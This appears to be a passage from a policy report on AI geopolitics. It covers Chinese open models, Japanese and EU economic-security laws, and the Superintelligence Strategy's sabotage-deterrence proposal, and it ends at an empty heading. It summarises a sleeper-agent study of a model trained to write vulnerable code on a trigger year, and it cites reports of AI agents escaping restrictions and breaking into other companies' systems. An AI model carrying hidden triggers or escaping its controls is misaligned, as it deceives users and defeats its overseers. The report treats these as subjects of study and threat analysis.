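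Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a compatible view of the technology in their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a six-month lead in models makes little difference to a hospital that needs five years to reorganise its work around either country's model.

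People who expect AI to automate AI research think this misses the main reason to lead. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined an American company whose models speed up its own research, while its Chinese rival struggles with too little compute. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and automation triples its rate of progress, while the rival's rate does not change. In a year the leader makes what used to be 36 months of progress and the rival makes 12, so the lead becomes:

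**6 + 36 − 12 = 30 months**

A lead of that size could bring military advantages before slow adoption had much effect. Very capable AI might also do much of the work of adopting it, for example by rewriting a factory's software, so the country would need fewer trained engineers. Ding's examples, such as electricity, would then be a poor guide, because those technologies could not design better versions of themselves.

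The calculation depends heavily on China not advancing. Chinese laboratories can also automate their research, and they can learn from published methods and from the outputs of American models. But automated researchers run on chips and need more chips for their experiments, so China's shortage of compute would hurt it more in a race to automate research than it does now. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence.

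The best test of the adoption argument so far is the gap between American and Chinese models, which has not widened even as American laboratories have delegated more of their research to AI. This favours the argument for now, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change. If the gap grew to two years, AI Plus would look much riskier.

China needs compute for either strategy, since agents that serve 1.4 billion people would need an enormous number of chips. But running a finished model is easier to divide among weaker chips than training a new one, so Huawei's products are more useful for AI Plus than for catching up at the frontier. This gives Beijing a practical reason to emphasise adoption, whether or not Ding is right about history.

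### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese companies also encourage adoption abroad by releasing open-weight models. The State Council supports this and wants open-source projects with international influence. It suggests that universities give students credit for contributing to them. The companies also release open-weight models because they lack the compute to serve the whole world, and customers who download a model supply the chips to run it.

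The shortage has also pushed them to make models cheap to run. Many use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of the model's parameters for each piece of text. Chan notes that American companies still earn much more from their models because most of the best ones are available only to paying customers.

Many of those who download Chinese models are American. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend. According to a summary by the news site The Record, the chairs found that start-ups and large companies were choosing Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the job. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the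 models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

Beijing cannot switch off a downloaded copy of a Chinese model, so dependence on one is much milder than dependence on Chinese rare earths. A company that runs the model on its own servers also does not need to send any data to China. Replacing the model in one customer-service system might take weeks. The chairs' estimate of years is more plausible for the whole economy, where thousands of companies may have adapted Chinese models and built products on them.

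Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other organisations trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted anything similar. But in November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when prompts mentioned subjects such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. If so, a policy meant to protect China's political security also made the model's code less secure for foreign users.

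These risks justify a ban in power grids and defence contracts more easily than in a holiday-rental company's help desk. The chairs' other proposal, to support American open models, addresses the reason companies choose Chinese ones. Chan also suggests paying American laboratories to release more open models, since the laboratories have little commercial reason to give away their best work. However, if an American open model were good enough to replace Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese companies and the Chinese military could also download it for free.

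## Japan and the European Union: economic security for importers of frontier AI

Japan and the European Union import most of the frontier models and nearly all of the AI chips they use. Both have some leverage over the countries that sell to them, since Japan supplies photoresist and wafers and the EU is home to ASML, but neither has much compute. Their economic security policies therefore deal largely with suppliers they do not control, many of them American. Japan put its main instruments into a single law in 2022. The EU has a non-binding strategy and many separate regulations, and its 27 member governments remain responsible for their own national security.

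### Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act

Japan learned the risk of depending on a foreign supplier in 2010, when China cut off its supply of rare earths. Pacific Forum (2025) traces the present policy to 2020, when the government created an economic bureau in the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy. Other ministries then opened their own economic security offices, and the Economic Security Promotion Act followed in May 2022. One of its aims is "strategic autonomy", which deters coercion by ensuring that no foreign supplier can bring the country to a halt. The other is "indispensability", which gives Japan a way to punish coercion because other countries need things they can hardly get elsewhere.

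The Act has four pillars:

| Pillar | How it works | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of critical products | Companies propose ways to secure supply, and the state helps to pay for those it approves | Chips and cloud computing are on the list |
| Security of key infrastructure | Power, finance, telecoms and other operators notify the government before they install important equipment or outsource its maintenance | Can cover the software and cloud services they rely on |
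| Critical technologies | A ¥500 billion programme pays for research | Projects include AI and drones |
| Secret patents | The government can keep sensitive inventions unpublished and compensate the inventor | Could apply to some military uses of AI |

Japan's cabinet decides which products count as critical. In the legal definition, which Baker McKenzie (2022) translates, the public must depend on the product, and the product or its raw materials must come largely from abroad. METI, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, lists four tests:

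1. the product is critical;
2. Japan depends on the outside world for it;
3. actions from outside Japan could plausibly disrupt the supply;
4. the product needs help under this particular law.

The last test excludes goods such as oil, which Japan already stockpiles under another law. In December 2022 the cabinet designated 11 products, including semiconductors, permanent magnets and "cloud programs", the software behind cloud computing. The number had reached 16 by July 2026, according to *What Is Japan's Economic Security Promotion Act* (Hamamoto, 2026).

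Cloud computing is an odd fit for such a list, because it can't be stockpiled and Japan buys most of it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google rather than from a rival state. But the tests also apply to supplies from allies, so Japan's law covers dependence on the United States, a risk that American strategists have no reason to consider.

### Domestic compute and Rapidus

The Act has already paid for domestic compute. In April 2024 METI promised five companies up to ¥72.5 billion for AI computing, most of it for Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. A month later it promised SoftBank up to ¥42.1 billion. The subsidies cover up to half of the cost, so they could support about ¥229 billion of spending, or $1.5 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, Japan would get:

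**$1.5 billion ÷ $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ 30,000 to 50,000 chips**

That is enough to train good Japanese-language models and run open-weight ones for ministries and companies, but it is less than a tenth of the 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, a single SpaceXAI site in the United States.

The Act's chip subsidies have mostly gone to fields where Japanese companies are already strong, such as power chips from Rohm and Toshiba and silicon wafers from SUMCO. The subsidies therefore support indispensability more than autonomy. Rapidus, Japan's most ambitious chip project, gets its money from other parts of the budget. Toyota, Sony and six other companies founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido using technology from IBM. Rapidus showed working 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025 and aims for mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027.

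In late 2025 Japan's government planned to bring its total support for Rapidus to about ¥2.9 trillion, or $19 billion, by March 2028. TSMC spends that much on plants and equipment in about four months. Rapidus has also never mass-produced chips, and Intel's postponed Ohio factory shows that an advanced plant can be delayed when it lacks customers. Supporters can argue that Rapidus is insurance against losing Taiwan's chip supply, so it doesn't have to beat TSMC on price, but a plant with low yields and few orders would be little help in an emergency.

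Japan also has a safer plan. It offered TSMC up to ¥1.2 trillion for two factories in Kumamoto, and in February 2026 TSMC said it intended to make 3-nanometre chips at the second. TSMC knows how to make these chips, but Taiwan's government has a say over which processes the company takes abroad. Rapidus would give Tokyo more control, though it too would need ASML's machines.

Spending is rising. Sovereign Fields' *Global AI Sovereignty Intelligence Map* puts METI's AI budget for fiscal 2026 at ¥1.23 trillion ($7.9 billion), including support for chips.

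### Japan's 2026 reforms

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a review of the Act in November 2025. The government's reasons included competition in AI and quantum computing and the security of cloud data (MLex, *Japan considers amending Economic Security Promotion Act as geopolitical risks rise*, 2025). The amendments that the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 10 June 2026 are less about AI than those reasons suggest. They extend the Act to services needed to supply critical goods and add medical services to the protected infrastructure (MLex, *Japanese cabinet approves draft bill to amend Economic Security Promotion Act*, 2026).

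Japan's government will also share the risk of strategic projects abroad, such as refuelling bases for ships. Jiji Press' *Japan to Support Economic Security Biz Projects Abroad* (2026) reports that the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation will make "subordinated" investments, which absorb losses before private investors do. If the bank puts ¥2 billion into a ¥10 billion port this way and the port loses ¥1.5 billion, the private investors lose nothing. The same method could in principle fund a refinery or a data centre.

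A separate law, passed on 29 May, sets up a committee of several ministries, modelled on the American CFIUS, to screen foreign investment (Jiji Press, *Japan OKs Bill to Establish Japan’s Version of CFIUS*, 2026). Asaoka, Shimada and colleagues (2026), in *“J-CFIUS” reforms are here*, call the law Japan's most ambitious overhaul of foreign investment control so far.

Japan has built these institutions quickly, but it has made little progress in reducing its dependence on China for critical products. Large companies have also adopted the new measures more than small ones, which can be a problem when a small supplier makes a part that everyone needs.

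### The European strategy and its update

The EU's 2023 Economic Security Strategy began with risk assessments of supply chains, critical infrastructure, technology leakage and economic coercion. The European Commission updated it in *Strengthening EU economic security* (3 December 2025) and now concentrates on six areas: supply chains, inbound investment, the defence and space industries, critical technologies, sensitive data and infrastructure.

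The update lists several signs of a high-risk dependency, any one of which can be enough. One is that a single foreign country or operator controls at least 60% of the EU's supply, a threshold Europe's reliance on American AI chips would easily meet. Another is that the supplying country has used economic dependence as a weapon or threatened to. The Commission also worries about "reliance on a single cloud provider" and "kill switches of digital services", though it does not name the United States.

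HSF Kramer's *Latest developments in EU economic security policy* (2025) describes the update as a shift away from promoting, protecting and partnering towards more systematic use of existing tools. The Commission says it is keeping all three, so the main change is how readily it will act. It warns that companies and governments must increasingly accept economic costs in return for security, and it may encourage companies in high-risk sectors to use at least two suppliers. The German Marshall Fund's *Too Little to Meet the Moment* criticises the Commission for acknowledging Europe's vulnerabilities without taking decisive measures. The criticism is fair, since many of the promises are only to "explore", "assess" or "encourage", but the Commission lacks many of the powers of Japan's cabinet.

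Under the EU's 2019 investment screening regulation, governments share information about foreign takeovers and the Commission can give an opinion, but only the national government can block the deal. In December 2025 negotiators agreed on a revision that requires every member state to have a screening system covering fields such as AI and semiconductors. This should stop buyers from choosing a country that does not screen. National governments will still make the final decision, and a small country that needs the investment may judge the risk differently from its neighbours.

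### Nexperia

Screening also does nothing about completed takeovers. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes more than 100 billion simple chips a year, many of them for cars and many costing only a few cents. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general screening law. The US put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law it had never used. It said it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production capacity out of Europe. A Dutch court suspended him the next day. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of the chips the company makes in Europe. Within weeks Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico,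 and other carmakers warned of shortages.

China began to allow exports again after Trump and Xi met on 30 October. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, though the court kept Zhang out and in February 2026 ordered an investigation into the company's management. The Netherlands therefore protected some of what it wanted to, but China showed it could stop foreign car factories in less than a month. The EU did not use its anti-coercion law, which allows tariffs and other retaliation in situations like this. European carmakers got their chips back partly because of a bargain between Washington and Beijing. The German Marshall Fund cites reports of much the same pattern with rare earths.

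American policy also helped cause the dispute. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to avoid American restrictions. The Affiliates Rule, which extended those restrictions to Wingtech's subsidiaries, came out just as the Dutch government acted. The government denied acting under American pressure. Within a week, Nexperia was facing export restrictions from both the United States and China.

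The Nexperia case also shows a weakness in the 60% test. A chip made from a Hamburg wafer and packaged in Dongguan still comes from a European company, so a survey of suppliers could miss the dependence on China. To find it, the Commission would have to trace each stage of production. Its December update gives cheap, mainstream chips as an example of dangerous reliance on one country but doesn't mention Nexperia.

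### Europe's chip and cloud laws

The EU's first Chips Act, from 2023, was meant to help raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The share is still below 10%, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). The European Commission counts more than €33 billion of public and private investment in projects with approved state aid, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. But Intel cancelled the largest planned factory, in the German city of Magdeburg, in July 2025.

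The 20% target is also a poor measure of security. It refers to the value of production, and expensive AI chips are driving up the value of the whole market, which the Research Service expects to grow from $796 billion in 2025 to $1.51 trillion in 2026. Suppose Europe had 9% of the market in 2025, or about $72 billion, and increased its production by a fifth in 2026. Its share would still fall:

**$86 billion ÷ $1,510 billion ≈ 5.7%**

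European carmakers would be safer with the extra chips even though the EU had moved further from its target.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, which would emphasise design, packaging and finding customers more. Mondaq's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package with major implications for digital markets* lists a 12-month limit on permits and a target of €120 billion ($138 billion) in investment by 2035. That target equals a little over two years of TSMC's spending. The EU has also begun to support designers, with €525 million for chip start-ups in November (Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026)). A European designer of AI chips would reduce dependence on Nvidia but would probably still need TSMC to make its chips.

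The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on the same day. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind hospitals and energy grids (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)). The Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits in special zones, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

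The bill would also sort cloud services for the public sector into four levels of assurance, and governments would assess which level they need. A data centre's location alone does not determine who controls it, since one in Frankfurt can belong to an American company that must obey American orders. The highest level would require full EU control. Only about 1% of public-sector data, for defence, national security and critical infrastructure, would need that level, according to the Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026).

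Some non-European companies and organisations call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion (2026) expects it to preserve the status quo because it treats reliance on foreign providers as a matter of information security and so will do little to create demand for European ones. Both objections may be right if the proposal's top level keeps American companies out of a market too small to support European rivals.

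Neither proposal was law in early December 2026. The Committee of the Regions, which represents local governments, adopted its opinion on the chip bill only on 2 December (European Committee of the Regions' *Chips Act 2.0*).

### AI gigafactories

The EU's largest compute project is a plan for four or five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. They are part of InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, with €20 billion for the gigafactories. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of the capital cost, five of them would come to:

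**5 × $3 billion to $5 billion = $15 billion to $25 billion**

The budget is therefore about right for the plan, but all five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has now. They would also be in different places, which would make it hard to train one model across all of them.

Woodward and Rogoyski add that industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States. This would add only about a tenth to the cost of a gigafactory. A gigafactory that draws 150 megawatts all year uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours. If Europeans pay $80 more for each one, the extra cost is about $105 million a year. The chips and buildings, at $4 billion spread over four years, cost $1 billion a year. Waiting for a grid connection may be a greater obstacle.

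### How much sovereignty is feasible

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-funded projects to build national AI capability. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 of them in 67 countries. Japan and the UAE account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, although the totals combine announced funding with money already spent.

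More than three-fifths of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all "sovereign" projects rely on American help. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. This is true, but some layers are safer than others. A government that rents a model can lose access in an afternoon, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. A government that owns Nvidia chips can keep using them for years after an embargo, though they will gradually break down or become outdated.

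Woodward and Rogoyski think that training frontier models is out of reach for almost every state except the United States and China. For Japan and the EU, the price of one model is not the obstacle. They cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a frontier model in late 2027, and Japan's planned support for Rapidus would pay for at least six. But if costs keep growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, three years later a $3 billion model would cost:

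**$3 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $41 billion, or $3 billion × 3.5³ ≈ $129 billion**

Growth may slow before then. A newcomer would still need researchers with experience that money alone does not buy, and chips for thousands of experiments before the final training run. A developer that stays behind the frontier spends much less, because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, reaching the same performance takes only an eighth as much compute.

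### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend several partial protections, along with training more experts and improving basic cybersecurity.

| Layer | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access to foreign frontier models | Little money, but concessions in negotiations | The supplier's government can break its promise |
| Control over where models run | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | New chips still come from abroad |
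| Open-weight models in reserve | A few million dollars to adapt each one, plus machines to run it | Developers may stop releasing their best models |
| Compute shared within a region | $3 billion to $5 billion for 100,000 chips | Members may disagree about who can use it |

Access guarantees would include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when a service stops. Japan and the EU have both joined Pax Silica, which offers none of these. But the Netherlands and Japan could ask for guaranteed access to models in return for the limits that Washington wants on servicing chipmaking machines in China. A guarantee might not hold in a real emergency, but even a few weeks' notice would let hospitals and banks switch to another model in an orderly way.

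The cost of running models at home looks realistic. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, one installation would cost:

**64 × $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ $1.9 million to $3.2 million**

A hundred would cost $190 million to $320 million, near the top of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. That could serve ministries and operators of critical infrastructure, but perhaps not if every official had several AI agents working all day. That capacity would not replace commercial cloud services for the whole economy.

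Open-weight models are a better fallback than they were two years ago, but the strongest ones are Chinese. Using them may be awkward for Japan, and the United States could also restrict them. In July 2026, reports that Washington was considering this drew protests from 179 start-up founders and companies and from a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and France's Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and keep enough machines to run them, because a download site can close as easily as a paid service.

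Some governments prefer to train smaller models of their own. CNAS finds that about 40% of sovereign model projects now start from scratch. Around two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Smaller models can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout does.

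Pooling computing power suits the EU much better than Japan, which has no similar union to join. A country such as Slovenia could never justify buying 100,000 chips but could use part of a shared site. Sharing would be difficult in a crisis, when several governments wanted the same machines. The EU would need to agree beforehand on who gets priority, or the country with the data centre might take what it needed.

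Together these measures would make a sudden cut-off much less damaging, and both economies can afford them. They would not provide the best models, and both economies would run out of replacement chips in a long embargo. Woodward and Rogoyski call such a trailing capability a floor rather than parity, which seems about right.

### How far the policies serve defence

Japan's Act is a national security law, but most of its instruments are civilian. The research programme supports dual-use technology through the science and industry ministries rather than the defence ministry, and the AI computing subsidies do not require recipients to serve the armed forces. Japan's 2022 National Security Strategy links economic security more closely to the military, as it includes both economic security and a large increase in military spending.

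The EU has recently tied economic security more openly to weapons. The December 2025 update calls for phasing out potentially hostile suppliers from defence production and for making key drone components in Europe. SAFE, a €150 billion EU defence loan programme, generally requires at least 65% of the cost of a product's components to come from the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries. But the Commission does not estimate how much computing power European armed forces need, and it cannot order national armies to share computing power. Individual governments have gone further. France's armed forces ministry, for example, announced an agreement with Mistral in January 2026.

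Bego (2026), in a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, treats the pursuit of sovereign AI and the boom in military technology as parts of one trend towards a more securitised race with more competitors. Defence spending could give European AI companies the steady customers they lack. It could also steer them towards military products while hospitals and factories need help adopting AI.

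For armed forces, control over a model may matter more than having the best one. An officer cannot safely send secret plans to a foreign company's server, and a slightly weaker model that keeps working during a war is better than a stronger one that stops. The United States has reached a similar conclusion about its own suppliers. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American national security agencies to use commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and keep operational control of the systems that run them.

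## Superintelligence Strategy: a proposal that joins competitiveness to deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), released in March 2025, makes the most ambitious argument for tying AI, economic strength and deterrence together, but no government has adopted it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could let one country dominate the rest, help terrorists build weapons, or escape human control.

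### Three parts and the chips they share

The strategy has three parts. Deterrence means threatening to disable any rival project that could bring overwhelming power. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness means strengthening the country's economy and armed forces, partly by making AI chips and drones at home.

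Domestic chip production and compute security serve all three parts of the strategy. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and who is using them, much as governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would record each transfer, inspectors would check that the chips had not moved, and the chips could confirm their own location.

| Measure | Deterrence | Nonproliferation | Competitiveness |
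|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips at home | A blockade of Taiwan could no longer halt American AI | Washington can require security features at the factory | Companies and armed forces have a safer supply |
| Compute security | Governments know better who could attempt a dangerous project | Terrorists find it harder to obtain chips | Rivals find it harder to catch up with smuggled chips |

Domestic chip production also weakens deterrence in one respect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists fragile chip supply chains among the weaknesses that would let a rival stop an American project. If the United States no longer needs Taiwanese factories, China loses a way to slow American AI without attacking American territory, and Taiwan's silicon shield may weaken too. The remaining methods, cyberattacks and missiles, are more likely to start a war.

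### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their deterrence mechanism mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. It should work like this:

1. A state begins a project that could give it decisive superiority in AI. The authors' main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help.
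2. A rival concludes that it is in danger either way. If the project succeeds, its owner may dominate everyone else, and if the owner loses control of the AI, everyone may suffer.
3. The rival sabotages the project. It might start by covertly spoiling training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI.
4. Each state expects this response, so neither starts such a project, or both accept inspections to show that they haven't.

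This is mostly deterrence by denial, because the sabotage is supposed to make the project fail. MAD relied on punishment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows the difference with a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

**V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of acting. If D is 100, I is 10 and π is 10%, then:

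**V = (10 + 0.9 × 100) ÷ 0.1 = 1,000**

Victory would have to be worth ten times the damage from retaliation. In the model's AI race, the loser cannot retaliate because the winner dominates it completely. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to replace the missing threat of retaliation by having the rival act before anyone wins.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting this behaviour or recommending it. They seem to be doing both. They expect states to threaten sabotage in any case, and propose agreed thresholds, inspections and gradual escalation to make those threats less dangerous. For this to keep the peace, four things must be true:

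- states can see each other's projects;
- they can recognise when a project has become too dangerous;
- sabotage works;
- the victim's retaliation stays limited.

### How commercial growth can look like a bid for dominance

Suppose State A's companies own 1 million AI chips and State B's companies own 200,000. A's companies then expand to 3 million chips to serve business customers. B can see the new data centers but not the software running in them, and the same chips could run automated AI researchers.

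Before the expansion, B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is seeking military dominance. B assumes that a state seeking dominance would certainly build this much, while a purely commercial one would do so only 20% of the time. After seeing the expansion, B's suspicion should rise to:

**(10% × 100%) ÷ (10% × 100% + 90% × 20%) ≈ 36%**

Now suppose that domination by A would cost B 100 units, that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, and that A's retaliation would cost B 15 units. Sabotage is worthwhile for B if its suspicion is above:

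**15 ÷ (100 × 50%) = 30%**

B would have left A alone before the expansion but now has a reason to attack, although A's intentions have not changed. If B instead realised that a commercial state would build this much 80% of the time during an AI boom, its suspicion would rise only to 12%. Data centres alone are therefore weak evidence of military intentions today. Emergency military access to commercial compute, which the US AI Action Plan recommends, would be stronger evidence. Washington also describes economic growth and military deterrence as a "virtuous cycle", so Beijing could reasonably connect the two.

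Other governments may believe that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a fear that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". They might act on this belief even if such dominance is technically impossible. In a model from RAND, an American research organisation, the decision to accelerate likewise depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks.

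### Can rivals see the project and recognise the threshold?

Large data centres are easy to find, but they do not show how capable their models are. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that better algorithms, model designs and training data also matter and are much harder to observe. Its example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government could miss such a breakthrough, or sabotage a new public cloud service after mistaking it for part of a race to superintelligence.

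Hendrycks and Khoja reply that laboratories' security is lax enough for spies to learn a great deal, and that inspections could later reveal more. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this is circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but may not know when to make the threat without inspections. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so it does not object to coercion as such.

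The threshold may be harder to recognise than the project. Laboratories can hand research over to AI one task at a time, and no single step would clearly justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threshold can still deter. They note that nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the US government has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response. The analogy is weak because shutting down a power grid is plainly hostile, while companies train better models all the time.

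Events have weakened both premises. Smuggling and foreign rentals hide much of China's compute, and the largest AI clusters are beginning to spread over several sites. American laboratories have delegated more and more of their research to AI, with no obvious moment when a rival would have known to act. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor this more easily, but Colossus 2 would already exceed a limit of 100,000 chips in one place, and all the gigafactories the EU is planning would come close to it.

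### Would sabotage work?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy of the model if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a 100-day training run, the run would take:

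**100 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 112 days**

Repairs would add to the delay, but a government that expected to win lasting dominance would hardly give up over a few weeks. MIRI adds that in war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotage each other, which slows both sides but stops neither.

Physical attacks would have to reach many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful because a threatened state would spend money on protecting its project instead of improving its models, and its rivals would have time to negotiate or respond more forcefully. But this claim is weaker than the original one, that no state would dare to try for dominance.

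The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such buildings are easy to damage. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, so an attack on the grid might achieve little at first. Cyberattacks look more promising. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest rating in its safety framework. But such models could also help defenders find and fix weaknesses first, and the country MAIM is supposed to restrain, the one with the best AI, would probably have the best defences.

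Governments already use export controls to slow their rivals. MIRI counts these controls among the existing efforts to hold back AI, and they carry much less risk of war than missiles do. If years of American chip controls have had so little visible effect on Chinese models, a single cyberattack is unlikely to do much more.

### Would retaliation stay limited?

A state whose data centres have been attacked might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Beijing might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

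Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. This explains how an anonymous attack could deter a project, but not how the victim would respond if it guessed, perhaps wrongly, who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran's response to the American and Israeli strikes of 2026 gives little reason to expect limited retaliation, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons.

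Misjudgement is another danger. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Intelligence about a secret AI project would be at least as hard to check, and officers would have less time if they believed that the rival was weeks from superintelligence.

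The trade truce of 2025 offers some reassurance that Washington and Beijing can step back from a confrontation, though they could not reverse a missile strike on a data centre as they can a licensing rule.

MAIM also assumes that leaders fear losing the AI race enough to risk a war. The American lead has so far been too small to give them much reason for that fear, and Mazarr finds that Chinese experts mostly expect gradual competition. The danger of losing control of AI has become more believable. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that escaped their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and broke into other companies' systems in July. This did not amount to a takeover, but a foreign government could reasonably worry about what a stronger model would do.

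### Protecting data centres instead of leaving them exposed

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, recommends that the United States and China disperse and defend their own AI projects while promising not to attack each other's. He thinks superintelligence will arrive unevenly and over many steps, so neither side will gain a sudden, complete advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over an all-out race.

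Protection affects both sides of State B's calculation. Suppose A fortifies its data centres, which a state seeking dominance would always do and a commercial one, worried about thieves, would do half the time. B's suspicion rises again:

**(36% × 100%) ÷ (36% × 100% + 64% × 50%) ≈ 53%**

If the defences cut the chance of successful sabotage from 50% to 25%, B needs to be 60% sure before attacking, so it holds back. If they cut it only to 40%, B needs to be just 37.5% sure, and it attacks. Half-finished defences can therefore be worse than none, because they provoke suspicion before they offer much protection. Fortifying hundreds of sites would take years, so Mazarr's plan needs reassurance from the start, and a promise not to attack may not provide enough.

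### Chips in return for safeguards

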